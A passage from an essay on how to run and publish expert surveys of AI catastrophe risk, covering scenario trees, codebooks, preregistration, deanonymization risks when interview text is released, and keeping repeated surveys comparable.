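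Trees are attractive for a survey because part of each one can be checked within a few years. A survey team could ask Carla how likely AI-written malware is to black out several countries by 2030, and how such a blackout would change her 5%. The main objection is that trees take a lot of work to build. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and a survey team could build trees only for the few most probable scenarios.

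### What to publish

Readers need the full codebook, including the order of precedence and every change made after coding began, since Carla's correction alone more than halved the figure for war. They also need the coder agreement for each category and, if a language model coded the answers, its error rates on a hand-coded sample.

The original and reclassified estimates should appear side by side, as in the table of means above. If a team publishes only the reclassified estimates, readers have to trust both its coding and its list. Publishing each expert's own figures is even better, because readers can then merge categories or calculate medians themselves. Kemp and colleagues published all their participants' anonymised score sheets.

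Jiang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends publicly registering the plan for an elicitation before it starts. A team that draws its categories from the answers can't register those categories in advance, but it can still commit to its event definition, its rule for adding a category and the figure it will report as its main result. Committing to these early makes it harder to choose whichever version gives the most striking number.

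The written answers are the hardest part to share because they can reveal who wrote them. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI in their work, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned a publication. Using widely available AI tools, Li linked six of those 24 to specific works and in some cases identified the scientist. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extends the test to all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 verified matches, or 3.4%, though nobody outside Anthropic has the true identities to check them against.

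Survey answers are shorter than interviews, but they can still identify the people who wrote them, because experts on AI catastrophe are a small group and many have already published their favourite scenario. A colleague might recognise Carla from her malware story without using any software. Even a number can identify someone who has given the same unusual figure in public.

Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details. But people who consent at the start don't yet know what they will write. In the second wave, the team can show experts their exact words and ask for consent again. If an expert refuses, the team can publish the category and probability of each of that expert's scenarios without the text. Researchers who want to recode the answers could read the originals under a confidentiality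 agreement.

Repeating the survey later creates another problem, because new answers may require new categories. The lists from the two horizon scans differ substantially. Kemp and colleagues attribute this to a broader definition of the field, new participants and new research, but nobody knows how much each contributed. They kept the scoring method largely the same, and rejected a proposal to score plausibility, novelty and impact separately, partly to keep the scans comparable.

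A survey team that changes its list of scenarios can separate the effect of the new list from a change in opinion by giving a random half of the experts the old list. Suppose experts gave war a mean of 1.5% in the first survey. Three years later, those who see the old list give it a mean of 2%, and those who see a new, longer list give it 1.2%. If the experts in the two surveys are comparable, concern about war has risen by 0.5 percentage points, while the new list has lowered the figure by 0.8 points. A team that used only the new list would have reported that experts had become less worried.
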